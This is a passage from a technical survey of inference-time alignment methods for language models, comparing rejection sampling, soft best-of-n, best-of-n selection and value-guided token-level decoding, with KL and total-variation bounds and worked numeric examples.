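A service that must answer within a few seconds cannot wait indefinitely for an acceptance. *Energy-Inspired Models* (2019) describes truncated rejection sampling, which makes at most T draws and returns the last one if it rejected all the others. The output is an exact sample from the target with probability 1 − (1 − α)^(T−1), where α is the probability of accepting a draw. Otherwise, it is an ordinary draw from the base model.

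With a limit of 15 draws, the sampler in the example falls back on the base model 38% of the time, and C appears in 9.7% of outputs instead of 14.9%. The total variation distance from the target distribution is 0.088. With a limit of 50 draws, the sampler falls back 3.3% of the time and the distance is 0.008. A limit equal to the coverage is not enough, but each time the limit is raised by that amount again, the error falls by a factor of about 2.7.

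Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a version that doesn't need r_max. It first estimates Z from a batch of base draws, then runs a truncated loop with a ceiling based on that estimate. If the user supplies a tolerance δ and a number M that is at least four times the coverage, the total variation distance is at most δ after no more than about 8M · log(4/δ) draws. In the example, δ = 0.01 allows up to 2,900 draws, whereas a user who knows r_max needs 15 on average. Choosing M also depends on the coverage, which a user who doesn't know the highest reward is unlikely to know.

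Block and Polyanskiy study sampling when the ratio π(y)/p(y) is unbounded. Their sampler discards outputs whose ratio exceeds a threshold and applies ordinary rejection to the rest. The number of draws it needs to come within ε of the target in total variation is roughly proportional to χ²/ε, where χ² is the variance of the ratio under the base model. If one knows only the KL divergence of the target from the base model, the guarantee requires a number of draws that grows exponentially with that divergence divided by ε. They also construct pairs of distributions for which no rule that picks one of n draws does substantially better. Rejection sampling is therefore close to optimal in the worst case, though a particular target may be easier.

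### Picking from a fixed batch

The other classical approach is importance sampling with the base model as the proposal. It draws a fixed number n of outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), which statisticians call resampling with self-normalised importance weights. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) named it soft best-of-n, because the pick approaches the top-scoring output of the batch as β approaches zero. The method requires neither Z nor r_max, it can generate all n outputs in parallel, and the compute required is known beforehand. Unlike rejection sampling, however, it is biased for every finite n.

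An exact formula for the output distribution qₙ shows where the bias comes from:

qₙ(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) · E[1/(average weight of a batch that contains y)].

Here the weight of an output is exp(r/β), and the expectation E is over the other n − 1 members of the batch. The target has 1/Z in place of this expectation. When n is small, y's own weight makes up a large part of the average. For C in a batch of two, the average is at least 10.5, while Z is 1.35, so the procedure returns C far too rarely. As n grows, each output's weight matters less and the average approaches Z.

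The next table gives the share of C and the KL divergence KL(π ‖ qₙ) for several batch sizes. In the target, the share of C is 14.9%. The last column gives an upper bound on the divergence, explained in the next subsection.

| Batch size n | Share of C | KL(π ‖ qₙ) in nats | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.333 | 1.129 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 0.211 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3.4% | 0.121 | 0.421 |
| 16 | 8.2% | 0.025 | 0.123 |
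| 100 | 13.3% | 0.001 | 0.021 |

With 16 draws, soft best-of-n is slightly closer to the target than truncated rejection sampling with the same maximum number of draws, at a total variation distance of 0.067 against 0.082. With 100 draws, soft best-of-n has a distance of 0.016 and truncated rejection has a distance of about 0.0002. The error of truncated rejection shrinks geometrically as the limit rises, and the procedure usually stops long before it reaches the limit. Rejection is therefore better for a user who has a reliable value for r_max and can wait for a variable number of draws, while soft best-of-n is better when r_max is unknown or only a few draws are possible.

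### How the bias falls as the batch grows

The upper bound in the table comes from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*:

KL(π ‖ qₙ) ≤ log(1 + CV²/n).

CV² is the variance of exp(r/β) under the base model divided by the square of its mean. It equals the χ² of Block and Polyanskiy and is 2.09 in the example. The effective sample size of a very large batch is n/(1 + CV²), which gives the 32% of n from the previous section. For large n the bound is close to CV²/n, so ten times as many draws reduce it to about a tenth.

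The proof replaces the expectation in the formula for qₙ with a smaller and simpler quantity, which makes the bound easy to compute but loose. At n = 100, the bound is almost twenty times the true divergence. The shortfall in C's frequency does shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n once the batch is large, from 1.6 percentage points at n = 100 to 0.2 points at n = 1,000.

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the paper gives a version that does not require knowing CV²:

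KL(π ‖ qₙ) ≤ sinh²(1/(2β))/n,

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. To guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 nats, this bound requires 3 draws at β = 1 and about 55,000 at β = 0.1. The rate of 1/n is the same at both temperatures, but the constant in front of it is so different that the rate alone says little about the number of draws one needs.

The paper also finds that, for texts made of independent parts, the required number of draws grows exponentially with the number of parts. In the ten-sentence example, 1 + CV² is 3.09 to the tenth power, about 80,000, so the first bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 nats only after about 760,000 draws. That is far fewer than the 550 billion that an exact sample takes, because an approximate sampler can miss the rarest and best texts and still meet this target. If one could score the sentences separately, about 2,100 draws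 would give the same guarantee.

A more recent result concerns how far soft best-of-n moves from the base model. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that for every batch size

KL(qₙ ‖ p) ≤ KL(π ‖ p).

The output distribution is thus never further from the base model than the target is. In the example, the two sides of the inequality are 0.011 and 0.333 for n = 2. If a developer chose β to limit the departure from the base model, a small batch will not exceed that limit. The output may still be far from the target, since a batch of one satisfies the inequality simply by sampling from the base model.

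The result requires that the base model and the target can produce the same set of outputs and that KL(π ‖ p) is finite. A learned reward with finite scores meets the first condition, but a hard rule that forbids some outputs does not. The result allows unbounded rewards and still holds when CV² is infinite, where the 2025 bound is useless.

Phan and colleagues also supply a way to estimate the shift from the batch itself. If λ₁ to λₙ are the probabilities of picking each member, one computes

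D̂ = log n + λ₁ log λ₁ + … + λₙ log λₙ.

This quantity is zero when all the weights are equal and approaches log n when one output has nearly all the weight. Its average over many batches is at least KL(qₙ ‖ p) and exceeds KL(π ‖ p) by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats. For n = 2 in the example, the average is 0.028. Based on a numerical search, they suspect that the largest possible excess is nearer 0.15. In their simulations, averaging over 16 batches was enough for a reliable upper bound, and 64 batches gave a value very close to the true average. The simulations used at most 1,000 possible outputs, so they don't show how many batches would be needed for a language model whose very good answers are very rare.

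### Weighted majority voting

For questions with a definite answer, such as arithmetic problems, one can use the same weights in a vote. One draws n worked solutions, sums exp(r/β) over the solutions that end in each answer, and returns the answer with the largest total. Faria and Smith point out that this procedure, known as weighted majority voting, is importance sampling applied to answers instead of whole texts.

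Suppose six solutions to a problem give three different answers. Three solutions end in 12 and have a reward of 0, two end in 15 with a reward of 1.5, and one ends in 18 with a reward of 2. At β = 1 the total weights are 3.0 for 12, 9.0 for 15 and 7.4 for 18, so the weighted vote returns 15. A majority vote would return 12, and picking the solution with the highest reward would return 18. At β = 0.5 the weighted vote also returns 18, because the lower temperature gives the solution with the highest reward more weight than the two ending in 15 combined.

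Soft best-of-n with the same six solutions at β = 1 would return a solution ending in 15 only 46% of the time. The vote always returns the answer with the most weight, so it does not sample from the target. As n grows, each answer's share of the weight approaches its probability under the target, and the vote returns the most probable answer. Users usually want this when only one answer can be right. For open-ended text, where two outputs are almost never identical, Faria and Smith replace exact agreement with a measure of word overlap and choose the output with the highest weighted average similarity to the others.

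Grouping by answer helps when many different solutions lead to the same result, because the vote can estimate an answer's total probability even if no solution appears twice. But the rewards don't affect which solutions are sampled from the base model. If only one solution in a hundred reaches the correct answer, a batch of fifty will miss it about 60% of the time, and no reweighting can select an answer that isn't in the batch.

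## Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n generates n outputs with the base model, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. It needs no temperature, maximum reward or training, which helps explain its popularity. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls it "a form of rejection sampling", and reports from AI laboratories often call it "rejection sampling". Unlike von Neumann's algorithm, best-of-n always returns one of its draws, and its outputs follow a different distribution from the target, one with a simple exact formula.

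### The distribution of the winner

Let F(y) be the probability that a single base draw has a reward of at most r(y), and let F⁻(y) be the probability that its reward is strictly below r(y). The draws are independent, so none of the n exceeds r(y) with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all of them fall below r(y) with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. The highest reward in the batch equals r(y) when no draw exceeds it and at least one reaches it. The probability that best-of-n returns y is therefore

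bₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

Beirami and colleagues prove this for a finite set of outputs with distinct rewards. If several outputs have the same reward and the procedure breaks ties at random, they share the probability in proportion to their base probabilities.

In the three-answer example, F is 0.90 for A, 0.99 for B and 1 for C. With 16 draws, best-of-n returns A with probability 0.90¹⁶ = 0.185, B with probability 0.99¹⁶ − 0.90¹⁶ = 0.666, and C with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁶ = 0.149.

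| n | A | B | C | KL from the base model | KL from the target at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.177 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.241 | 0.030 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.361 | 0.049 | 0.329 | 0.119 |
| 16 | 0.185 | 0.666 | 0.149 | 1.44 | 0.627 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.366 | 0.634 | 3.14 | 1.17 |
| no limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.61 | 1.90 |

At n = 16, C's share matches its target to three decimals. But B appears in 66.6% of outputs instead of 18.2%, because a single B among fifteen copies of A is always selected, just as a single C would be. The KL divergence from the base model is 1.44 nats, while the target's is 0.33. The expected reward is 1.11, so at β = 1 the objective J is 1.11 − 1.44 = −0.33, compared with 0.12 for the base model without selection.

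The formula depends on the rewards only through F and F⁻, so only the ranking of the rewards matters. The target at β = 1 would produce C 2.3% of the time if C's reward were 1.01 instead of 3, and 99.5% of the time if it were 10. Best-of-16 produces C 14.9% of the time for all three rewards, so its agreement with the target on C in the example is a coincidence.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, assume that people always prefer the output with the higher reward, so they consider preference judgements able to supply only a ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two rewards also determines how reliably people prefer one output to the other. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so under this model it discards information that the labellers provided, such as that output C beats output A far more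 reliably than output B does.

### How far selection moves from the base model

For many years, researchers computed the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model as

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The expression is exact when no two draws ever have the same reward. Let u be an output's rank, the fraction of base draws that score no higher. For base draws, u is uniform between 0 and 1. Best-of-n multiplies the density at rank u by n · uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over the selected outputs. The average of log u over these outputs is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

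Real outputs are discrete, and Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is only an upper bound for discrete outputs. If the base model gives one of two answers with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the three-answer example, the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16, where the true value is 1.44. At n = 1,000 it gives 5.91, although the divergence cannot exceed 4.61.

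*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound in another way that also covers tied rewards and infinite sets of outputs. The proof writes each reward as a non-decreasing function of an exponentially distributed random variable. The divergence between the distribution of the largest of n such variables and that of a single one is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Converting the variables into rewards, and the rewards into outputs, cannot add information, so the divergence cannot increase.

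The formula's error is small when repeated outputs are rare. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two base draws coincide. If no output has probability above one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats at n = 16. Long open-ended answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones do not. When Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, a small chat model, on questions such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around n = 20.

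They propose an estimate that uses the base probability ε of the output that best-of-n returned:

(1 − ε)ⁿ [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] log([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε).

In the three-answer example at n = 16, its average is 1.47, close to the true divergence of 1.44. They conjecture that the average is never below the true value. Tens of thousands of random trials are consistent with this, but nobody has proved it.

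Other measures of distance from the base model have similar bounds. Mroueh shows that the total variation distance is at most n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)). This bound is 0.25 for two draws and 0.78 for sixteen, so picking the better of two outputs can change the frequency of some property by up to 25 percentage points.

The average reward rises slowly with n. If rewards under the base model have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, Mroueh proves that no method can raise the average reward by more than σ times the square root of twice the KL divergence of the method's output distribution from the base model. For best-of-n, this limit is 1.92σ at n = 16 and 3.44σ at n = 1,000. If rewards are exactly normal, the actual gains are 1.77σ and 3.24σ, so drawing about 60 times as many samples less than doubles the gain.

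### The argument from long outputs

Despite the mismatch in the example, several theoretical results suggest that best-of-n comes close to the target distribution. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) the result concerns very long texts, and the proof needs three premises:

1. The base model draws each of the m tokens independently from the same distribution.
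2. The reward of a text is the sum of rewards for its tokens.
3. The number of draws grows exponentially with length, as n = exp(mδ), where δ is the KL divergence per token that the target may have from the base model.

Under these premises, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the target, divided by m, approaches zero as m grows.

The proof starts with how often each token appears in a text. A text of m tokens drawn from the base model has a given set of frequencies with probability roughly exp(−m · K), where K is the KL divergence of those frequencies from the base model's. So a batch of exp(mδ) draws is likely to contain texts with every set of frequencies for which K is below δ, and hardly any for which K is above δ. The best text in the batch has nearly the highest reward possible with K below δ, which is also the reward of the target.

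Suppose a sampler's KL divergence from the base model is no greater than the target's, and its expected reward is at most ε lower. A lemma then shows that its KL divergence from the target is at most ε/β. In the three-answer example with n = 5, best-of-n meets the first condition, since its divergence from the base model is 0.329 nats and the target's is 0.333. Its expected reward is 0.508, compared with 0.630 for the target, so the lemma's bound is 0.122 nats. The actual divergence from the target is 0.119 nats. Although the two distributions are almost equally far from the base model, best-of-5 produces B twice as often as the target and C a third as often.

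The theorem's least realistic premise is the number of draws, which is about 485 million for a 200-token answer with δ = 0.1. If a developer instead keeps n at 16 as answers get longer, the budget per token approaches zero. The base model, best-of-n and the target then all converge per token, so the theorem is true but uninformative.

Dividing the KL divergence by text length can also make a large difference between two distributions look small. A divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats over 500 tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of texts with some property could then differ by as much as 50 percentage points between the distributions.

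Independent tokens are unrealistic for language. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) instead lets each token depend on a fixed number of earlier tokens, and the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on two neighbouring contexts of that length. With exp(mδ) draws, the divergence per token again approaches zero, so the result holds without independence, but it still relies on the exponential number of draws and on local rewards. A penalty for repeated phrases can be local in this sense, but a learned reward model scores the whole answer at once, and whether an argument reaches the right conclusion can't be judged by adding up scores for short passages.

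For finite n, Mroueh bounds the divergence of best-of-n from the target whose KL budget is log n. With rewards between −M and M, the bound is

√(2π) · M · (exp(2M/β) − 1)/β · n^(−1/2).

For a fixed β, the bound falls as n grows, but a larger budget requires a smaller β, and the bound depends on β through an exponential. In the three-answer example at n = 16, the bound is about 700 nats, while the true divergence is 0.91 nats.

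Yang and colleagues also ran numerical checks without long texts. For random base models and rewards over more than 1,000 outputs, the divergence from the target stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. These figures are much more encouraging than the bound, but they depend on how the random rewards were generated, and a learned reward model's scores may be spread very differently.

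### The argument from win rates

Gui and colleagues judge a sampler by its win rate, the probability that its output scores at least as well as a fresh draw from the base model. If rewards are continuous, so that ties never occur, best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1). It loses only when the fresh draw scores higher than all n candidates, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1) because all n + 1 draws come from the same model and are equally likely to score highest.

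The distribution with the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence from the base model multiplies each output's base probability by exp(c · u), where u is the output's rank and c sets the strength. Best-of-n multiplies it by a power of u instead, and its win rate is similar at the same KL divergence. The difference is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal distribution about 67.6%.

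The assumption of continuous rewards matters little. Gui and colleagues prove that the resulting errors in the KL divergence and the win rate approach zero as the probability of the most likely output approaches zero. Even in the three-answer example, which violates the assumption badly, the optimal distribution with the same KL divergence as best-of-5 gives the answers probabilities of 0.590, 0.361 and 0.048, almost identical to those of best-of-5.

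This optimum, however, is the target distribution for a different reward. It tilts the base model by rank, while the usual target tilts it by the raw score r. In the example, best-of-5 has a win rate of 65.5%, counting a tie as half a win, compared with 62.1% for the usual target. But the usual target has a higher average reward, 0.630 against 0.508. Best-of-n often replaces A with B, which is enough to win a comparison, while the usual target puts more weight on the rare answer with the very high score. The result therefore supports best-of-n for developers who care about winning comparisons, but it doesn't show that best-of-n samples from π.

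Gui and colleagues also favor best-of-n for a practical reason, which is that it doesn't require estimating the KL divergence. Training with a penalty has to estimate it from a finite sample, and the training may exploit errors in the estimate. In their dialogue experiments with n = 8, best-of-n raised the win rate considerably and changed the average length of the answers little. It requires n draws for every answer, which they try to avoid by training a model to imitate the procedure.

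The method with the highest win rate for a given divergence may not have the highest win rate for a given amount of computation. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a loop that draws samples until the reward reaches a threshold. With continuous rewards, best-of-4 wins 80% of the time at a divergence of 0.64 nats. A loop that accepts half of all draws wins only 75% of the time, at a higher divergence of 0.69 nats. A loop that accepts a quarter of all draws needs four on average, as many as best-of-4, and wins 87.5% of the time, but its divergence is 1.39 nats.

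### The spread of the rewards

Whether best-of-n comes close to the usual target for some β depends on the distribution of the base model's rewards. Balasundaram and Rameshwar determine when the match is exact for single-step outputs with continuous rewards. Best-of-n weights an output by uⁿ⁻¹, where u is its reward quantile under the base model, and the target weights it by exp(r/β). These agree for every output only if r equals β(n − 1) log u plus a constant. Rewards then have a maximum, and an output's shortfall from it follows an exponential distribution. If the mean shortfall is s, best-of-n samples exactly from the target at β = s/(n − 1).

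For a vocabulary of d equally likely words with rewards of this form, the match is approximate, with a divergence of about n/(8(n − 2)d²). For ten draws and a thousand words, the divergence is less than a millionth of a nat.

Faria and Smith consider rewards that follow a mixture of bell curves, a pattern they observed in their own experiments. Under what they call strong assumptions, best-of-n then approximates the target at a temperature that depends on n. For a single bell curve with standard deviation σ, their formula is

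β = σ / [√(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π)/(2√(2 log n))].

This gives 0.62σ for 16 draws and 0.32σ for 1,000. The approximation is rough because multiplying a normal distribution of rewards by exp(r/β) raises its mean without changing its width, whereas selecting the best of n draws also narrows the distribution. At n = 16, the selected outputs' rewards have a standard deviation of only a little over half of σ. Best-of-n therefore produces both mediocre and exceptional outputs less often than a reweighted distribution with the same average reward.

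For each spread of rewards, the next table gives the KL divergence of best-of-n from the target, with β chosen to minimize that divergence.

| Rewards under the base model | n = 16 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential shortfall from a ceiling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform between two limits | 0.002 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Bell curve | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| The three answers | 0.54 | 0.33 | below 0.001 |

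When rewards are uniform, rank and score are the same up to scale, so the result of Gui and colleagues also applies to the usual target. When rewards follow a bell curve, the mismatch grows with n, but more slowly than the divergence from the base model, falling from 15% of that divergence at n = 16 to 11% at n = 1,000. A theorem about divergence per token can therefore hold while the total divergence increases. In the three-answer example, the mismatch disappears at n = 1,000 only because best-of-n and a target with a very small β both return C nearly every time.

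Khalaf and colleagues proposed a variant called Best-of-Poisson in 2025. According to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026), it draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution instead of fixing it, and the result closely approximates the target if rewards are uniform. A short calculation shows why. If the Poisson distribution has mean μ and the sampler redraws the count whenever it is zero, the probability that every candidate has a rank of at most u is (exp(μu) − 1)/(exp(μ) − 1). The winner's density at rank u is therefore proportional to exp(μu), which is exactly an exponential tilt by rank. Because μ need not be a whole number, developers can set the tilt's strength as finely as they can set β.

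This version also requires uniform rewards to match the target. With μ = 16, it gives the three answers probabilities of 0.202, 0.650 and 0.148, so B is still more than three times as likely as under the target at β = 1. Randomizing the number of candidates smooths the tilt by rank but does not recover the gaps between scores.

### Bias without a fixed target

Best-of-n has no β, so its sampling bias can be measured only against a target specified separately. For the three-answer target at β = 1, the bias falls from 0.177 nats for a single draw to 0.083 at n = 3, then rises towards 1.90 nats, the divergence of a system that always answers C. Soft best-of-n instead keeps getting closer to the target as the batch grows. Faria and Smith describe this as the central difference between best-of-n and methods with a stated target, which approximate that target better with more computation. In best-of-n,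 more draws push the output towards whatever the reward model scores highest, which is harmful if those scores are wrong.

The number of draws n thus sets the strength of selection, as β does elsewhere, so it cannot also be used to improve accuracy. Best-of-n samples exactly from its own distribution bₙ for every n, and nearly exactly from the tilt by rank when each output is rare. Its bias relative to the usual target depends on the spread of the rewards, which varies between prompts, so a fixed n corresponds to a different β for each prompt.

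## Guiding generation token by token

Rejection sampling, reweighting and best-of-n all apply the reward only after the base model has finished an output. When good outputs are rare, these methods generate many complete texts for each one they return. But a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler can adjust these probabilities before drawing each token. With the right adjustments, a single left-to-right pass gives an exact draw from the target distribution.

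### The value function

How much to favour a token depends on what is likely to follow it. The value function V assigns a number to every partial text:

V(y₁…yₜ) = the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the base model's completions y of y₁…yₜ.

For a complete text, V is simply exp(r/β). For the empty text, it is the partition function Z.

The target probability that an output begins with y₁…yₜ is the sum of p(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z over all its completions, which equals p(y₁…yₜ) · V(y₁…yₜ)/Z. Dividing this by the same expression for the text that is one token shorter gives

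π(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) = p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) · V(y₁…yₜ) / V(y₁…yₜ₋₁).

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so a sampler can multiply each next-token probability by the value of the text that would result, rescale the products to sum to one, and draw a token. When the rescaled probabilities are multiplied over a whole text, the values cancel in pairs, which leaves p(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result in a form that adds log V to the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities.

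Suppose that in the three-answer example B and C both begin with "Actually", while A begins with "The". At β = 1, the value of "The" is exp(0) = 1. The value of "Actually" is 0.9 · exp(1) + 0.1 · exp(3) = 4.46, because 90% of its completions are B and 10% are C. The base model writes "Actually" 10% of the time, and the correction raises this to 33.1%. After "Actually", the same rule selects C with probability 0.451, so C appears in 14.9% of outputs, which matches its probability under the target distribution.

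### Coverage for one token at a time

When the vocabulary is large, a sampler can draw each token by rejection instead of computing a value for every candidate. The amount of computation then depends on the action-level coverage, the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any next token, given the text so far. An "action" can be a single token or a short block of tokens. In the example, the factors are 3.31 for "Actually" and 4.51 for C after "Actually", so the action-level coverage is 4.51. The product of the two factors, 14.9, is the coverage for the whole answer.

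Because the factors multiply, rejecting whole texts can take 2¹⁰⁰ draws for a text of 100 tokens, even if no factor exceeds 2. With the same factors, rejecting one token at a time takes at most 200 token draws on average. The saving is exponential because each rejection discards one token instead of a whole text. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the running time with exact values is roughly the action-level coverage times the length of the text.

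The values are hard to compute exactly, because V of the empty text is the partition function Z. In practice, samplers use an estimate of V, which researchers often call a process verifier or process reward model.

### Learning value estimates from completed outputs

The usual way to learn a value estimate is regression. Developers sample many complete outputs from the base model, compute exp(r/β) for each, and train a network to predict this number from the beginning of the text. The prediction that minimizes the average squared error is the average over completions, which is V by definition. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the estimate would converge to the true value function. Rohatgi and colleagues trace this approach to FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) and controlled decoding (Mudgal and colleagues, 2024). When the goal is a yes-or-no condition, the value is the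 probability that the finished text will satisfy it.

Rare successes are a problem here too. At β = 0.5, the training target for C is about 403, but C follows "Actually" only one time in ten. A small training set may contain no such completion, and the network would then learn a far lower value. Regression still requires finding good outputs with the base model, but most of that search happens during training, and many later draws can reuse the results.

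*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the reward r and then exponentiates the prediction. This gives the exponential of the average reward, which is smaller than the required average of the exponential whenever the reward is uncertain. In the example, the average reward after "Actually" is 1.2. Using exp(1.2/β) for the first token and exact values for the second would produce C 12.2% of the time instead of 14.9% at β = 1, and 47% instead of 72% at β = 0.5. The sampler is therefore biased even if the network predicts the average reward perfectly, and it too seldom produces risky openings that occasionally lead to excellent endings.

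Each training text also shows only one way to complete each of its beginnings. Hu and colleagues found that networks trained to predict the final reward at every position tended to give nearly the same value to all tokens, especially later in the text. They instead required only that the average prediction over a text match its reward. This produced more varied values and higher scores, but the requirement doesn't ensure that the value of any particular beginning is correct.

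### Steering without looking ahead

A simpler approach skips the training and applies the final test to the unfinished text. When the test is a constraint such as a grammar or a list of forbidden words, this is called locally constrained decoding. At each step, it removes the tokens that would break the constraint, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and samples from them. Every output satisfies the constraint, but the outputs usually occur with the wrong frequencies.

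Suppose a base model begins a text with X or Y, each with probability 0.5. It completes X without breaking the rule 90% of the time, and Y only 10% of the time, so 90% of its valid outputs begin with X. Locally constrained decoding still begins half its outputs with Y, because neither X nor Y breaks the rule by itself. It then forces those outputs into one of the few continuations of Y that the rule permits, however odd.

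Rohatgi and colleagues give an example from a small language model that had to write a story without the letter "e". Under locally constrained decoding, it wrote that Vicky wanted to buy "two hamburgars". The sampler had presumably already produced the opening letters of "hamburgers" when the constraint ruled out the "e". A value function would have made those opening letters less likely.

Scoring unfinished text with a reward model causes similar problems, because the model was trained to judge complete answers. The ARGS method does this at every token. Hu and colleagues compared it with value estimates learned from complete texts, scoring the answers with a separate reward model. On 100 general requests, Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, averaged 1.81 without guidance, −9.57 with ARGS, and 3.13 or 5.53 with value estimates, depending on the training method. On 100 harmful requests, ARGS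 raised the average from −6.47 to −3.51, while the value estimates raised it to 12.99 and 16.25.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead, because the value estimates were trained on rewards from a larger reward model than the one ARGS used. It also measures reward rather than closeness to the target distribution. Hu and colleagues report that guiding only the 20% to 80% of tokens where the base model is most uncertain often gives the best balance of reward and computation. With exact values, leaving a token unguided is harmless only if all its likely alternatives have about the same value.

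### How small errors accumulate

Learned values are never exact, and Rohatgi and colleagues give two counterexamples in which modest errors badly degrade token-level sampling. The first is the task from the section on measuring bias, in which the base model draws the letters a, b and c uniformly and the reward is 0 for any string containing c. If the full length is H, a string of t letters has value (2/3)^(H−t) if it contains no c and 0 otherwise.

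Suppose the value estimate is correct except that it is 10% too high for every string that ends in a. The sampler still never writes c, but it writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of the target 50%. The total variation distance for a single letter is only 0.024. On average, though, a string of 100 letters has 2.4 too many a's, and a string of 1,000 has 24 too many. The standard deviation of the number of a's grows more slowly, from 5 to 16, so the two distributions become steadily easier to tell apart as the strings get longer.

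| Length | Excess of a's | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 15.8 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 238 | 50 | 0.98 |

The distances in the table use a normal approximation. At first they grow with the square root of the length, while the KL divergence grows in proportion to the length, from 0.11 nats at 100 letters to 1.13 at 1,000.

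Cohen and colleagues find a similar dependence on length for a much cruder form of guidance, which gives each vocabulary item a fixed correction and adds it at every step, whatever the context. If rewards lie between 0 and R, and the correction differs from the ideal one by at most ε at each step (after allowing for a constant shift), the approximation lowers average reward by at most R · ε · √(T/8) for T tokens. With R = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.35 at 100 tokens. At 1,000 tokens it exceeds 1, the whole range of the reward, so it is uninformative.

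In the second counterexample, the estimated value of y₁…yₜ is the true value of y₁…yₜ₋₁, so it ignores the latest token. The base model generates 0 or 1 with equal probability at every position, the reward is the share of 1s, and β is 1/H. Under the target distribution, each token is 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 73.1%. But the estimated value is the same whether the next token is 0 or 1, so the correction cancels when the sampler rescales the probabilities, and the sampler reproduces the base model.

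This estimate is always within a factor of 2 of the true value, but it gives no guidance. With rewards between 0 and 1, the objective J falls short of its best value by 0.12 at every length. The KL divergence from the target is 0.12 nats per token. At 100 tokens it reaches 12 nats, and the total variation distance is about 0.99. Such delays are plausible in practice, because a mistake in a proof or a program may become visible only after the next few words.

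### When errors do not accumulate

In both counterexamples, the estimates are inconsistent with one another. The true value of a partial text equals the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. In the first counterexample, the estimate is about 5% above this average for a valid string that ends in *a* and about 5% below it for one that ends in *b*.

A value estimate is called consistent if it satisfies this averaging rule everywhere. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a consistent estimate is the exact value function for the reward defined by its values on complete texts. Token-level sampling then draws exactly from the target distribution for that reward, so the only error comes from the difference between that reward and the intended one. If a consistent estimate is within a factor κ of the true value everywhere, the total variation distance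 from the intended target is at most √(2 log κ), regardless of text length. For errors of 10%, this bound is 0.44, and the bound for reward errors from the section on measuring bias lowers it to 0.11.

A network that learns values directly by regression is not guaranteed to be consistent. One way to guarantee consistency is to train a second language model and define the values through the ratio of its next-token probabilities to the base model's. The second model's probabilities add up to one at every step, which enforces the averaging rule. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this consistency explains why earlier experiments found such implicit values more effective for guiding single tokens, but they add that implicit values may be harder to learn.

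### A random walk that can delete tokens

The late estimate in the second counterexample is useless for choosing the next token, but it contains information about the previous one that a sampler could use if it could go back. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore propose VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking). It extends a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum devised in 1989 for sampling solutions to combinatorial problems.

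VGB starts from the empty text and repeats one step. With probability 1/2 it does nothing, a standard device to make sure that the walk settles down. Otherwise it either appends a token or deletes the last one, with these weights:

- for appending a token, the base model's probability of that token times the value estimate of the longer text;
- for deleting the last token, the value estimate of the current text.

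The empty text has no token to delete, and the only possible move from a complete text is to delete a token. Without deletions, the rule would be ordinary token-level sampling.

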